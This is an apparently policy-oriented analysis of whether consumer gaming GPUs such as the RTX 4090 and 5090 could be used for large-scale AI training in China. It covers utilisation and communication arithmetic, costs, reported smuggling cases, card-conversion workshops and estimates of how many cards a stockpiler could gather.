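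The next calculation needs the combined result, so the chip mostly has to wait for it. Suppose an RTX 5090 computes at 100 trillion FLOP/s, about half its training peak. It spends 0.53 milliseconds on its share of the arithmetic for one token and 0.62 milliseconds on communication. The communication time assumes 14.75 gigabytes per second, the rate that Luo and colleagues, who trained Puro-2B, measured on eight cards with the standard driver. An H100 computing at 500 trillion FLOP/s spends 0.11 milliseconds on the arithmetic and 0.02 milliseconds on communication at NVLink's full rate. The gaming card therefore waits more than half of the time, compared with about a sixth for the H100. The Puro-2B team avoided tensor parallelism.

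### Averaging gradients, and hiding the delay

A 14-billion-parameter model has 28 gigabytes of 16-bit gradients. To average them, the cards usually add up the gradients until each card holds the total for one slice, then pass the totals around. Each card sends almost twice the size of the gradients, or about 56 gigabytes. That takes 1.75 seconds over PCIe at 32 gigabytes per second and 0.12 seconds over NVLink at 450 gigabytes per second.

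Real transfers are slower than the links' rated speeds. Across 24 RTX 5090s in three servers, Luo and colleagues measured an averaging rate of 8.9 gigabytes per second. The rate rose to 19.9 when the cards could exchange data directly with the network adapter, which NVIDIA's driver normally blocks. The 14-billion-parameter exchange would take 6.1 seconds at the lower rate and 2.7 seconds at the higher one.

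Cards can do much of this while they compute. The gradient calculation starts with the last layer, so a card can send that layer's gradients while it works on the earlier ones. This part of a step takes about 4 FLOP per parameter per token, and averaging sends about 4 bytes per parameter. The number of parameters cancels out, leaving a simple condition for hiding the whole delay:

tokens per copy of the model in each step ≥ computing speed ÷ transfer rate

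A gaming card computing at 100 trillion FLOP/s needs about 3,100 tokens at 32 gigabytes per second, 5,000 at 19.9 and 11,300 at 8.9. An H100 computing at 500 trillion FLOP/s needs about 1,100 over NVLink. The 32 gigabytes per second PCIe link is 14 times slower than NVLink, but the gaming card needs less than three times as many tokens over it because the card also computes five times more slowly.

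Hiding the delay by overlapping communication with computation also takes memory, because the data in transit must be stored. *PIPEMESH* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) reports that the memory-saving schedules in systems like Megatron limit this overlap and leave accelerators idle for over 20% of training time. Gaming cards have the least memory to spare, so their users need such schedules most.

### What small clusters achieve

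*LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) presents a training program for gaming cards in a single server and compares RTX 4090s with L40S server cards. The table gives their speeds in tokens per second, with most of the arithmetic done in 8 bits. Utilisation is in brackets, with each operation measured against the peak speed for its number format.

| Model size | One RTX 4090 | Four RTX 4090s | Four L40S |
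|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4,300 (61%) | 16,500 (58%) | 21,000 (34%) |
| 14 billion | 2,000 (55%) | 7,800 (54%) | 10,000 (31%) |
| 32 billion | not listed | 3,400 (51%) | 4,200 (29%) |

Going from one card to four made training 3.8 to 3.9 times as fast, so each card lost very little speed. The L40S has more than twice the RTX 4090's rated training speed but was only about a quarter faster here. Schultheis and Alistarh think heat or power limits slowed it down.

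Training speed depended heavily on how the program moved data. With NVIDIA's standard communication library, the four RTX 4090s trained the 14-billion-parameter model at 4,300 tokens per second. Using the cards' dedicated copying hardware instead raised this to 7,800. The same change sped up the L40S cards by only 4%, because they can already exchange data directly. If a developer gets poor results running standard software on gaming cards, the software may be the cause.

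The Puro-2B team used more cards but a much smaller model, whose training state would fill one 32-gigabyte card. They trained it from scratch on 439 billion tokens with 24 RTX 5090s, then on another 960 billion with 96, taking 17.6 days in total. Each card sustained 238 trillion useful FLOP/s in the first phase and 192 trillion in the second, so four times as many cards gave about 3.2 times the training speed. Utilisation, measured against a peak that reflects the mix of 8-bit and 16-bit work, fell from 73% to 59%.

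The pipeline formula accounts for part of that fall. It gives an idle share of 1.5% for the first phase, which used two stages and 64 small batches, and 8.6% for the second, which used four stages and 32 batches. Luo and colleagues also attribute some of the loss to gradient averaging, which takes up a larger share of each step when steps are shorter.

The lower speed of 192 trillion is still three times the 63 trillion behind the million-card estimate. If a huge cluster could sustain it, a Grok 4-sized run would need only 335,000 RTX 5090s. Some of the difference in speed comes from the 8-bit format. In a matched test, 8-bit training was 1.36 times as fast as 16-bit training, or 1.34 times after allowing for a small loss of quality. Schultheis and Alistarh measured gains of about 1.5 times on larger models. These gains would reduce the requirement for the Grok 4-sized run from 1.02 million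 cards to between 680,000 and 760,000. The rest of the difference comes from the higher utilisation of a small cluster.

Luo, Gao and colleagues compared eight RTX 4090s with eight A800s on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. With their RoundPipe software, the gaming cards ran at least 76% as fast as the A800s did with existing software. But RoundPipe also made the A800s up to 1.47 times as fast on large models, so the 76% figure understates the gap between the chips themselves.

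### Why ten thousand cards are different

The Puro-2B team processed 6.3 million tokens in each step (1,536 texts of 4,096 tokens). Each card processed 262,000 tokens between averagings in the first phase and 66,000 in the second. If the same step were divided among 10,000 cards, each would process about 630 tokens.

Developers can put more texts in each step, but extra texts eventually add little to the quality of the update. Meta used up to 16 million tokens per step for Llama 3.1 405B, or about 3,900 texts of 4,096 tokens. If each small batch is one text, a simple pipeline needs about four texts per stage to keep its idle share at 20%. With one card per stage, 3,900 texts can therefore occupy only about 1,000 cards. Adding stages doesn't raise this limit, because a copy of the model with twice as many stages uses twice as many cards but also needs twice as many texts, so there can be only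 half as many copies.

Engineers can get round this limit by giving each card several separate groups of layers, cutting long texts into slices, or using larger steps and accepting that some of the extra data is wasted. Each of these might let them use a few times as many cards. The standard solution on accelerators is tensor parallelism, which lets several chips work on the same text at once. Meta trained its model on up to 16,384 H100s by splitting every layer across the eight chips of a server, and reported utilisation of around 40%. With the same split, RTX 5090s would spend more than half of the time waiting for each other.

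The 40% assumption for H100s therefore has direct support. Engineers pre-training Alibaba's Qwen models on clusters of 4,096 to 12,288 GPUs have also reached 39% of peak speed on a trillion-parameter model. For gaming cards, the evidence only covers clusters of up to about 100. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 64 RTX 4090s has reached 35%, but it is unclear which of the card's peak speeds that refers to. If it refers to the higher peak, which uses 16-bit accumulation, the same speed is 70% of the card's peak for training.

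A rough estimate for a very large gaming cluster can start from the 65% utilisation that Schultheis and Alistarh measured in 16-bit training of the 32-billion-parameter model on four cards. Suppose pipeline idling reduces this by 30%, communication that the cards can't hide reduces the remainder by 20%, and failures reduce it by another 15%. The result is 0.65 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.85, or 31%. The first two losses are similar to published measurements on much smaller or different systems, and the third is a guess. With slightly worse values for each, utilisation would fall below 20%. The small experiments therefore make 30% plausible without ruling out a figure as low as 15%.

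### Failures, heat and engineering time

Failures get more frequent as a cluster grows, and in ordinary training one failed chip stops all the others. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or one per 50,700 chip-hours. At that rate, 162,000 H100s would be interrupted every 19 minutes, and a million gaming cards every three minutes. If restarting from the last saved copy took ten minutes, the gaming cluster would usually be interrupted again before it finished restarting, and would make almost no progress. Its engineers would need a way to drop a failed group of cards and continue without it.

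Gaming cards may well fail more often than H100s under constant load. The Puro-2B run was too small to show whether they do. It used only 22,500 card-hours, and at Meta's interruption rate, a run of that size would more likely than not finish without an interruption.

Some errors don't stop the run. Electrical noise or radiation can flip a bit in memory, and in BF16, the most common 16-bit training format, flipping the wrong bit turns 0.01 into a number with 37 digits. Gradient averaging then spreads the damage to every copy of the model. Data-centre accelerators correct most such errors automatically. Gaming cards generally have weaker protection, although the RTX 5090's type of memory corrects some errors inside each memory chip. Developers can watch for sudden jumps in the training loss and go back to a saved copy, which takes time but costs little. Small errors that cause no jump are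 harder to notice.

Heat can slow cards more than communication does, as the L40S results show for cards designed for servers, and gaming cards draw more power. A Grok 4-sized run would also need about 128,000 servers with eight gaming cards each, compared with 20,000 servers of H100s. Every server needs a network connection, rack space and someone to replace its broken parts.

Engineering is expensive for a university but not for a project of this size. Fifty engineers at an assumed $200,000 each cost $10 million a year, or 0.5% of the price of a million cards. Delay is a more serious problem. If the engineers need six months to make the cluster reliable, the model is finished six months later, and the cards are partly idle until the cluster is reliable.

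### IAPS's estimate of the speed gap

IAPS estimated that accelerators would lead gaming cards threefold in 2025 and fivefold in 2035. For this estimate, it used published research and interviews with experts in distributed computing to judge how much speed gaming cards lose in a large cluster. It expected gaming cards to have "somewhat inferior throughput", mainly because of their lower peak speed and memory bandwidth.

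The later experiments fit the first figure reasonably well at small scale. In 16-bit training on four RTX 4090s, each card did about 107 trillion useful FLOP/s, and an H100 at 40% utilisation does 3.7 times as much. The RTX 5090s in the second phase of Puro-2B each did 192 trillion useful FLOP/s, mostly in 8 bits. If 8-bit training also makes an H100 1.36 times as fast, it does 2.8 times as much as one of these cards.

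Both comparisons overstate how fast gaming cards would be in a large cluster, because they compare the utilisation of small gaming clusters with that of a large H100 cluster. If a large gaming cluster achieves 30% utilisation, the H100 is 6.3 times as fast as the RTX 5090. The B200, also available in 2025, would be about 14 times as fast at 40% utilisation as an RTX 5090 at 30%. IAPS's figure is probably much too low for frontier training with the best available chips.

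The forecast for 2035 depends on which part of the chip limits training. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, a study from MIT, found that the 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs doubled every 1.44 years and their memory bandwidth every 3.3 to 3.5 years. Between the RTX 3090 in 2020 and the RTX 5090 in 2025, the top gaming card's training speed doubled about every 2.8 years and its memory bandwidth about every 4.7 years.

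If both bandwidth trends continue for ten years, a threefold gap grows to about fivefold, matching IAPS's forecast. If both arithmetic speed trends continue for that long, it grows to about thirtyfold. Large matrix multiplications depend mostly on arithmetic speed, so the gap in large training runs should end up well above fivefold unless NVIDIA lifts its cap on gaming cards. However, trends drawn from two gaming cards are weak evidence, and few hardware trends last another ten years.

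### Training that communicates rarely

The best case for gaming cards is that developers may not need fast links. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which several groups of chips each train their own copy of a model for hundreds of steps without exchanging data. The groups then average the changes to their copies and start again from the result. If they exchange data every 500 steps, the 56 gigabytes for a 14-billion-parameter model come to about 0.1 gigabytes per step, which ordinary internet connections can handle. A failure in one group also doesn't have to stop the others.

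The method has since worked at a much larger scale than in its first tests. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of it to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. The chips spent about 83% of the time computing. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its developers, who presented it in 2026 as the largest model trained this way over the internet, reported that communication took only about 6% of the time.

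Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule. That is a fortieth of GPT-4's training compute and about a thousandth of Grok 4's. In addition to the time lost to communication, copies of the model that drift apart between exchanges may need more data to reach the same quality.

Both runs used data-centre accelerators. Each participant in Covenant-72B supplied servers with eight B200s, which together have enough memory to hold the model and are connected by NVLink. DiLoCo reduces traffic between groups but not within them. A group of gaming cards training a 70-billion-parameter model would need at least 35 RTX 5090s in five servers, with the model split across the servers as a pipeline.

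A million cards would make more than 28,000 such groups, while published runs seem to have combined a few dozen at most. Each group's work adds less to the average as the number of groups grows. A developer could instead form eight groups of 128,000 cards, about as many groups as in DeepMind's first tests, but each group would then face all the problems of a large cluster. DiLoCo would help most with placing those groups at separate sites.

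### The cost of useful compute

For Puro-2B, Luo and colleagues calculated that the RTX 5090 offers about 2.7 times as much peak compute per dollar as the H200, at hourly costs of $0.31 and $4.00. Adjusting for utilisation of 30% on the RTX 5090 and 40% on the H200 reduces the advantage to about two times. At those prices, and with the H200 still at 40%, the gaming card is cheaper for the same amount of training compute as long as its utilisation stays above about 15%.

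But the $0.31 covers only the group's own hardware and electricity, while the $4.00 is a public rental price, which also has to cover the provider's profit and the hours when nobody rents the chip.

The next table compares the five-year cost of owning each kind of chip for the same amount of useful training compute. It uses Schultheis and Alistarh's price of $30,000 for an H100 and the RTX 5090's launch price. The assumed share of server and networking costs is $8,000 per H100 and $1,500 per gaming card. Electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the chips run constantly at full power, and cooling adds 30% to electricity use.

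| Cost over five years | One H100 | 6.3 RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $30,000 | $12,600 |
| Servers and networking | $8,000 | $9,500 |
| Electricity | $5,800 | $20,600 |
| Total | $43,800 | $42,700 |

The gaming cards cost less than half as much to buy, but their electricity costs cancel out almost all of the saving. Limiting the cards' power use would recover some of that saving. For small models, where gaming cards can match the H100's utilisation, 4.7 cards do the work of one H100 and cost about 27% less overall.

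The Puro-2B team paid about $1,763 a month for each eight-card server, or $13,200 per card over five years, which is almost twice the table's figure. At that rate, the 6.3 gaming cards would cost about $83,000, and they would be cheaper than an H100 only if the H100 cost more than about $70,000. A Chinese laboratory that can buy accelerators at anything near the American price therefore has little financial reason to build a large cluster from gaming cards.

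## Weighing the evidence that gaming cards are reaching Chinese AI servers

Gaming cards have reached China, and data centres there have put some of them into AI servers, but there is hardly any evidence that anyone has used them for large-scale training. The largest well-documented case seems to be Puro-2B, a small language model that a Tsinghua University team trained on up to 96 RTX 5090s. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, training it took about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute.

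News stories often fail to distinguish between gaming cards reaching China, being used in servers there, and training AI models. A photograph of boxed cards in Shenzhen shows only that the cards got there. A card rebuilt to fit a server shows that the workshop expected a server operator to buy it. To show that a laboratory trained a large model on such cards, an investigator would need something like a technical report, orders for fast network equipment, or records of the jobs the cards ran.

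### Cards that crossed the border

A gaming card in China is weak evidence of smuggling, because some models have never needed a licence and the RTX 4090 didn't need one until October 2023. An RTX 5090 is stronger evidence, because US rules already restricted it when it went on sale in January 2025, although exporters could use the notification procedure.

*NVIDIA’s “Banned” RTX 5090s Mysteriously Surface in China* (Zuhair) describes a large shipment of RTX 5090s that turned up around January 2026. The source is a Reddit post with a photograph of shrink-wrapped pallets. The boxes came from the card makers MSI and Gigabyte and lacked the "v2" label that marks the version NVIDIA is allowed to sell in China. Nobody reported how many cards there were. If a pallet holds about 100 boxes (a guess from the size of the packaging), a GPT-4-sized training run would take around 410 pallets and a Grok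 4-sized run more than 10,000.

The photograph is decent evidence that unmodified RTX 5090s reached China in bulk. Zuhair infers AI use from the card's large memory and from reports that Chinese workshops rebuild gaming cards for AI. That's plausible, but a wholesaler supplying computer shops would also buy cards by the pallet.

Prices would help show whether Chinese buyers want the RTX 5090 for games. The legal RTX 5090D V2 should run games almost as well but has less memory. If buyers pay much more for the RTX 5090, many of them probably want it for something else.

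The best account of how restricted cards travel is Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025). Journalists from the American hardware-review outlet spent about three weeks in Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan and recorded more than 12 hours of interviews. They met middlemen, users and repair shop owners. They also spoke to a Chinese national in the United States who was buying graphics cards, stripping them and shipping the chips to Chinese companies. One of the outlet's viewers met a smuggler who tested GPUs in the back of a Toyota Prius as he drove around the western states.

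These interviews establish that a supply route runs from American buyers to Chinese companies and that it includes graphics cards, but they don't establish its size. Each person the team met led to at least one more. That method works well for tracing a route from end to end, but it is a poor way to measure how much moves along it. Gamers Nexus put the black market at billions of dollars a year, but that figure covers high-end AI GPUs in general.

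The team also found a pile of GPUs that US rules now restrict, and met a professor who insisted that the cards were "legally obtained". That may well be true if they arrived before the rules covered them.

American prosecutors have named gaming cards in at least one smuggling case. In August 2025, authorities in California arrested two Chinese nationals, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran the company ALX Solutions. According to the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, they knowingly exported AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China. Manufacturing Digital's *Two Charged With Exporting NVIDIA AI Chips to China* lists the chips as H100s and RTX 4090s, which allegedly went through countries such as Singapore over three years. It is unclear how much of the money was for each product. One H100 costs about as much as 19 RTX 4090s at their launch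 price, so a case worth tens of millions of dollars could involve many thousands of gaming cards or very few.

### The Lui indictment

A much larger case followed on 1 October 2026, when the authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a small Californian company. According to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), he smuggled servers worth more than $300 million to China. Two days later, Connor linked both gaming cards to the alleged scheme in *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA* (2026).

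The details in other accounts concern data-centre accelerators. The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* lists the A100 and H100 among the chips and doesn't mention a gaming card. The one order it describes was for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, or about $282,000 each. If each server held eight H100s, that is about $35,000 per chip, far too much for gaming cards. Prosecutors say a packing list showed the servers going from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, and that one of Lui's partners later emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China.

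According to Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges*, prosecutors allege in the indictment that Earthmade bought and shipped restricted technology in 2023 and 2024. NVIDIA hadn't released the RTX 5090 by then, so if those dates cover the whole scheme, it can't have included that card. Indictments usually explain which products need a licence, and prosecutors may have mentioned the RTX 5090 as an example of one that does.

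The RTX 4090 was on sale throughout the period, so Lui could have shipped some. None of these accounts gives a quantity or date for such shipments, and the number could be zero. Even 1% of the $300 million would have bought about 1,900 RTX 4090s at the launch price.

These claims are still allegations. Lui faces one count each of conspiracy to break export law, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money, and Hindustan Times notes that the law presumes him innocent unless a court finds him guilty. A conviction wouldn't necessarily prove the claims about gaming cards, since the H100 servers alone could be enough to convict him.

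### What universities and the military buy

Chinese public institutions publish many of their tenders and contracts, which name the buyer and sometimes the purpose. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched these documents for restricted American AI chips. In *Covert Compute*, C4ADS (2026) found that universities and research institutions had acquired at least 56 of these chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

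C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), an earlier fact sheet on the same purchases, includes one example with gaming cards. Shanghai Maritime University asked for ten RTX 4090s and two A800 accelerators to control a container terminal remotely. It had not yet awarded the contract, so the document shows only what the university wanted to buy. The university has supplied a ship-design institute belonging to China State Shipbuilding Corporation, a state-owned defence manufacturer.

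The gaming cards would provide nearly three quarters of that order's peak training speed, but the order's total is less than that of three H100s. Remote control of cranes and vehicles mostly involves processing video and running already-trained models.

Gaming cards are probably a minority of the 56 chips, judging by the prices, although some of the contract values may include other equipment. The chips average about $30,000 each, roughly the price of an H100. If ten were RTX 4090s at an assumed $3,000, the other 46 would average about $36,000, which is believable for accelerators in China. If half were gaming cards, the rest would have to average nearly $58,000.

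C4ADS also used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Its summary doesn't separate gaming cards from accelerators, but the total value sets a rough upper limit on how many gaming cards these shipments contained. At the launch price, $13.4 million would buy 8,400 RTX 4090s, about a sixth of the number needed for a GPT-4-sized training run. The limit would be higher if smugglers understated the value of the goods, which is common.

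C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the number of diverted chips, because it counted only chips that the documents name. This is surely right, but the uncounted chips could be any mix of gaming cards and accelerators. The search also covered only restricted chips, so it would have missed every RTX 4090D and RTX 5090D V2, which a university can buy from a legal distributor.

*Deep Learning* (2026), by WireScreen, a company that maps the ownership of Chinese businesses, covers only Tsinghua University. It analysed 54 procurement records from November 2025 to May 2026 and found that the university had awarded contracts for A100s, H100s and RTX 5090s. Some suppliers were new companies, and several worked with defence-linked universities or with firms on the US Entity List. WireScreen's published findings don't say how many RTX 5090s the university bought. Even if every record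 were for one server with eight RTX 5090s, the total would be 432 cards, which would suit research like the university's Puro-2B project.

The military evidence is thinner. *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* (Burgiss, 2025) lists a January 2025 notice in which the logistics department of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, announced plans to buy a server with eight H100s and "4090 services". Burgiss gives no quantity for the services. The term suggests rented time on somebody else's cards, since another contract on the same list is for a university to rent H800s for AI models. The notice also states only an intention to buy, so it doesn't show that the department bought either the server or the services.

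### The workshops

The strongest physical evidence that gaming cards go into servers is that Chinese workshops rebuild them commercially. Photographs of the work began to circulate in late 2023, soon after BIS restricted the RTX 4090. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that a manager at one factory claimed to have processed about 4,000 of the cards in a month.

That number comes from one person with a commercial interest, and it describes an unusual month, when buyers had just learned that supplies of the RTX 4090 would shrink. Still, 4,000 cards have the training speed of about 670 H100s. At 4,000 cards a month, one workshop would need 13 months to process enough for a GPT-4-sized training run and 27 years for a Grok 4-sized one. Ten such workshops would take less than three years for the larger run. Nobody has published a count of the workshops or their output over a full year,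 so we can't estimate the total number of cards from this figure.

The workshops move the chip to a different circuit board, often with twice the memory, which gives an RTX 4090 48 gigabytes instead of 24. They also fit a cooler that lets several cards sit side by side in a server.

Doubling the memory helps most with running a trained model. A 70-billion-parameter model stored in 4-bit numbers takes up 35 gigabytes, so it fits on one converted card but not on an ordinary RTX 4090. Doubling the memory also helps with training, because the training state of a model that size would fill 24 converted cards instead of 47, and a pipeline with fewer stages spends less time idle. In the earlier example with 12 small batches, going from four stages to two reduces the idle share from 20% to 8%.

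Conversion doesn't make the chip faster. The PCIe link, the width of the memory bus and NVIDIA's cap on the Tensor Cores all stay the same. A GPT-4-sized training run would therefore still need about 50,000 cards, or perhaps modestly fewer with higher utilisation.

Conversion also does not add to the number of cards in China. Workshops mostly convert imported cards, so adding their output to imports counts the same cards twice. Repair is the exception because it recovers chips that would otherwise be scrapped. Gamers Nexus found independent shops that salvage working chips from dead boards and build them into cards with more memory than NVIDIA's own. The shops also repair ordinary cards, and the journalists did not regard them as part of the black market.

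### Resale and idle data centres

The clearest evidence of gaming cards in Chinese data centres is a 2025 Tom's Hardware report that operators were refurbishing and reselling RTX 4090Ds with 48 gigabytes of memory. This is stronger evidence than a photograph of a workshop, because it implies that the data centres had the cards. It isn't evidence of smuggling, because the RTX 4090D doesn't need an export licence.

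Spare capacity led to the sales. According to the report, customers occupied less than 20% of the capacity at some Chinese AI data centres. At 20% occupancy, a centre with 1,000 cards has 800 idle.

This conflicts with the idea that Chinese laboratories depend on gaming cards for training. A large training run keeps every card busy day and night for months, so a data centre at 20% use almost certainly isn't hosting one. Chinese developers were also short of accelerators at the time. If gaming cards had been a good substitute, the developers would probably have rented the idle ones before the owners gave up and sold them.

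The inference from low average use has limits. Owners may have built data centres in poor locations, or counted on subsidies more than on customers. A centre with a few hundred cards can't host a large training run, even if a laboratory wants one, because the run needs thousands of cards in one place. The figure also covers only some AI data centres, which may not be the ones with gaming cards. Low average use is also less surprising where the cards answer users' questions, because fewer people ask them at night.

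Resale makes the cards harder to track because US customs data would not record sales within China. A server operator might sell 500 cards to 50 small firms, leaving each with too few for a large training run. Or a laboratory could buy cards from several struggling operators and assemble them into a cluster.

### Who else wants these cards

IAPS judged that gaming cards suit "some compute-intensive workloads". Training a frontier model is among the least suitable of these. Gamers are the most obvious buyers outside AI. NVIDIA has designed at least three top-end cards specifically for China, which suggests that some buyers there want them for gaming.

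Studios that render films and buildings also buy the fastest gaming cards. Each card can draw its own frame, so the cards rarely exchange data. Detailed scenes need a lot of memory, which makes a 48-gigabyte card attractive.

A small company, such as a law firm or a clinic, may want to run a language model on its own premises to keep its documents private, and one server with eight gaming cards is enough for that. The RoundPipe experiments showed that such a server can also fine-tune an existing model.

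Inference may be the largest AI use of gaming cards. A model that fits on one or two cards doesn't need to exchange data with other servers, so slow links hardly matter. A company can add cards one server at a time and tolerate a few failures.

The table compares these uses with large-scale training by what an investigator might see.

| Use | Gains from 48 GB | Gains from a server cooler | Needs fast links between servers |
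|---|---|---|---|
| Games | hardly | no | no |
| Rendering | often | yes, in a render farm | no |
| Inference on a few cards | yes | yes | no |
| Fine-tuning in one server | yes | yes | no |
| Large-scale training | yes | yes | yes |

A 48-gigabyte card with a server cooler almost certainly isn't for games, but it could serve any of the other four uses in the table. The workshops' modified cards are therefore good evidence of professional use, but very little evidence of whether that use is training. Unmodified RTX 5090s could serve any of the five uses.

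### What can be counted, and the records that would settle it

Only a few figures in the public evidence are specifically for gaming cards. The factory manager claimed 4,000 RTX 4090s in a month, the Tsinghua team reported 96 RTX 5090s, and Shanghai Maritime University asked for ten RTX 4090s. Together these cards have the peak training speed of about 690 H100s, a thousandth of Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled accelerators.

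That ratio is not an estimate of the real one. Epoch AI could estimate the accelerator total because indictments and investigations supplied large sums, including one case in which prosecutors alleged the diversion of $2.5 billion in NVIDIA chips. It fed such figures into a simulation that draws thousands of random values from plausible ranges. Anyone who tried this for gaming cards would have to guess most of the ranges. The evidence above is consistent with either tens of thousands or hundreds of thousands of cards in Chinese servers.

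The missing numbers probably exist in private records. BIS knows from exporters' notifications roughly how many RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s could have reached China legally under the exception. Card makers put a serial number on each card and record which distributor received it. With a few legible serial numbers from the pallets of RTX 5090s, MSI or Gigabyte could name the company that bought them, although not everyone who handled them afterwards. Purchase orders and packing lists in the ALX and Lui cases should show whether gaming cards were a large part of either business.

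The best records of server use are the workshops' orders for parts. Each conversion needs a circuit board and a cooler that have no other purpose, and a handful of factories probably make them. Those factories' sales would give a better count of converted cards than photographs can. This count would miss unmodified cards in open racks, which the Puro-2B cluster might have used.

Evidence of large-scale training would have to come from networking equipment. A training cluster of 50,000 gaming cards has more than 6,000 eight-card servers, each with at least one fast network adapter, connected by thousands of kilometres of cable and rows of switches. An inference business with the same number of cards could use far cheaper networking equipment. A large order for fast adapters and switches from a company that had also bought tens of thousands of gaming cards would be the first good reason to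 think that somebody in China was training a large model on them.

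## Estimating how many gaming cards could be acquired and what they would add up to

Nobody outside China knows how many gaming cards are in Chinese servers, but market data put rough limits on how many a buyer could collect. Makers shipped 12.5 million desktop graphics cards (also called add-in boards, or AIBs) in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026), a summary from the market-research firm Jon Peddie Research. Including the previous three quarters, they shipped about 48 million cards in a year.

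The figures are approximate. The 10% growth in that title doesn't fit the previous quarter's figure of 11.8 million cards in *Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026), since a rise from 11.8 to 12.5 million is 6%. For the last quarter of 2025, the trade site I-Connect007 reported the firm's figure as 11.5 million, while PC Gamer's *The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (2026) later gave 11.9 million. PC Gamer also questions the quality of the data and notes that cards shipped are not the same as cards sold. Errors of a few percent hardly matter here, because the other inputs are much less certain.

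NVIDIA makes nearly all of these cards' chips. In mid-2025 it had 94% of the market for separate graphics processors, including those in laptops, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's Discrete GPU Market Share Surges To 94%*. But NVIDIA doesn't publish sales by model, so the number of top-end cards and China's share of them are matters of judgement. Only the first row of the table below comes from market research, and the percentages in the other rows are guesses.

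| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop cards shipped worldwide per year | 48 million | 48 million | 48 million |
| Top-end cards (2%, 4% or 6%) | 960,000 | 1.9 million | 2.9 million |
| Top-end cards sold in China (15%, 20% or 25%) | 144,000 | 384,000 | 720,000 |
| Cards one stockpiler could buy (10%, 25% or 50%) | 14,000 | 96,000 | 360,000 |
| Total after ten years | 144,000 | 960,000 | 3.6 million |

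The total depends most on the share of cards the stockpiler buys. Someone who bought a tenth of the top-end cards sold in China might go unnoticed, but buying half would empty the shops, push up prices and probably get BIS's attention. Smuggling would add to the total. In the middle case, diverting 2% of the top-end cards sold outside China would bring in another 31,000 a year.

Money is a much weaker limit. At the RTX 5090's US launch price, 96,000 cards would cost $192 million, which a large Chinese technology company could afford even if prices doubled.

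### The memory shortage

Prices rose in 2026, when memory chips ran short, but the shortage had not reduced the number of cards by the middle of the year. TechSpot (2026) reported that shipments of separate graphics processors rose 12.2% in the second quarter, even though the shortage had made them more expensive to build into computers. Peddie found that sales of high-end cards jumped as prices went up, and he suggests that people hurried to buy before prices rose further. Some of those buyers may have wanted the cards for AI, but shipment figures can't show whether they did.

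NVIDIA's revenue also suggests higher prices, a shift towards expensive cards, or both. Its graphics segment brought in $9.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, 62% more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Card shipments grew far more slowly. They reached 12.5 million in the spring quarter, 8% more than the 11.6 million reported for a year earlier in Peddie's *Q2’25 PC graphics add-in board shipments increased 27.0% from last quarter* (2025). The two growth rates cover different quarters, though, and the segment includes more than gaming cards.

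A shortage could hit cheaper gaming cards before the top one. At launch prices, the RTX 5090 sells for about $62 per gigabyte of memory, while the mid-range RTX 5070, which has 12 gigabytes, sells for $46 per gigabyte. If graphics memory is the bottleneck, NVIDIA has a reason to cut production of the cheaper card first. The greater threat to RTX 5090 supply is the more profitable RTX PRO 6000, which uses the same dies and memory.

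NVIDIA has also been securing its supply. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA's purchase commitments reached $390 billion in October, and that the company attributed most of the latest increase to multiyear memory contracts. Much of that memory is presumably for accelerators.

### The IAPS simulation

In a study of consumer GPUs that predates most of these figures, IAPS simulated a "stockpiler", meaning Chinese actors who try to acquire as many high-end gaming cards as they can. The simulation ran to 2035 under three sets of conditions.

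| Scenario | How the stockpiler gets cards | IAPS's view |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Legal imports, kept small enough not to provoke stricter controls | Likely, if controls on Chinese chipmaking largely succeed and policy on gaming cards doesn't change much |
| Massive investment | Very large legal imports, with broad access to the market | Implausible, because BIS would probably respond; an upper bound |
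| Improved enforcement | Fewer legal imports, supplemented by smuggling | The outcome that better policy and policing could bring about |

IAPS concluded that a well-resourced effort could gather hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement would cut that to about a third.

The table of market shares gives a similar range, from 144,000 to 3.6 million cards in ten years. This only weakly supports the IAPS estimate, because any such estimate depends on how much of the market a buyer can take before somebody reacts, and there is no good precedent for that. Still, on these figures, acquiring millions of cards would require something close to the high case for most of a decade.

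IAPS estimates that the stockpile would be large enough to repeat GPT-4's training quickly and, within five years, to support a run as large as the one IAPS expected for GPT-5. It would not be enough to keep up with the frontier, and it would amount to at most a fifth of the compute IAPS forecast from AI chips made in China.

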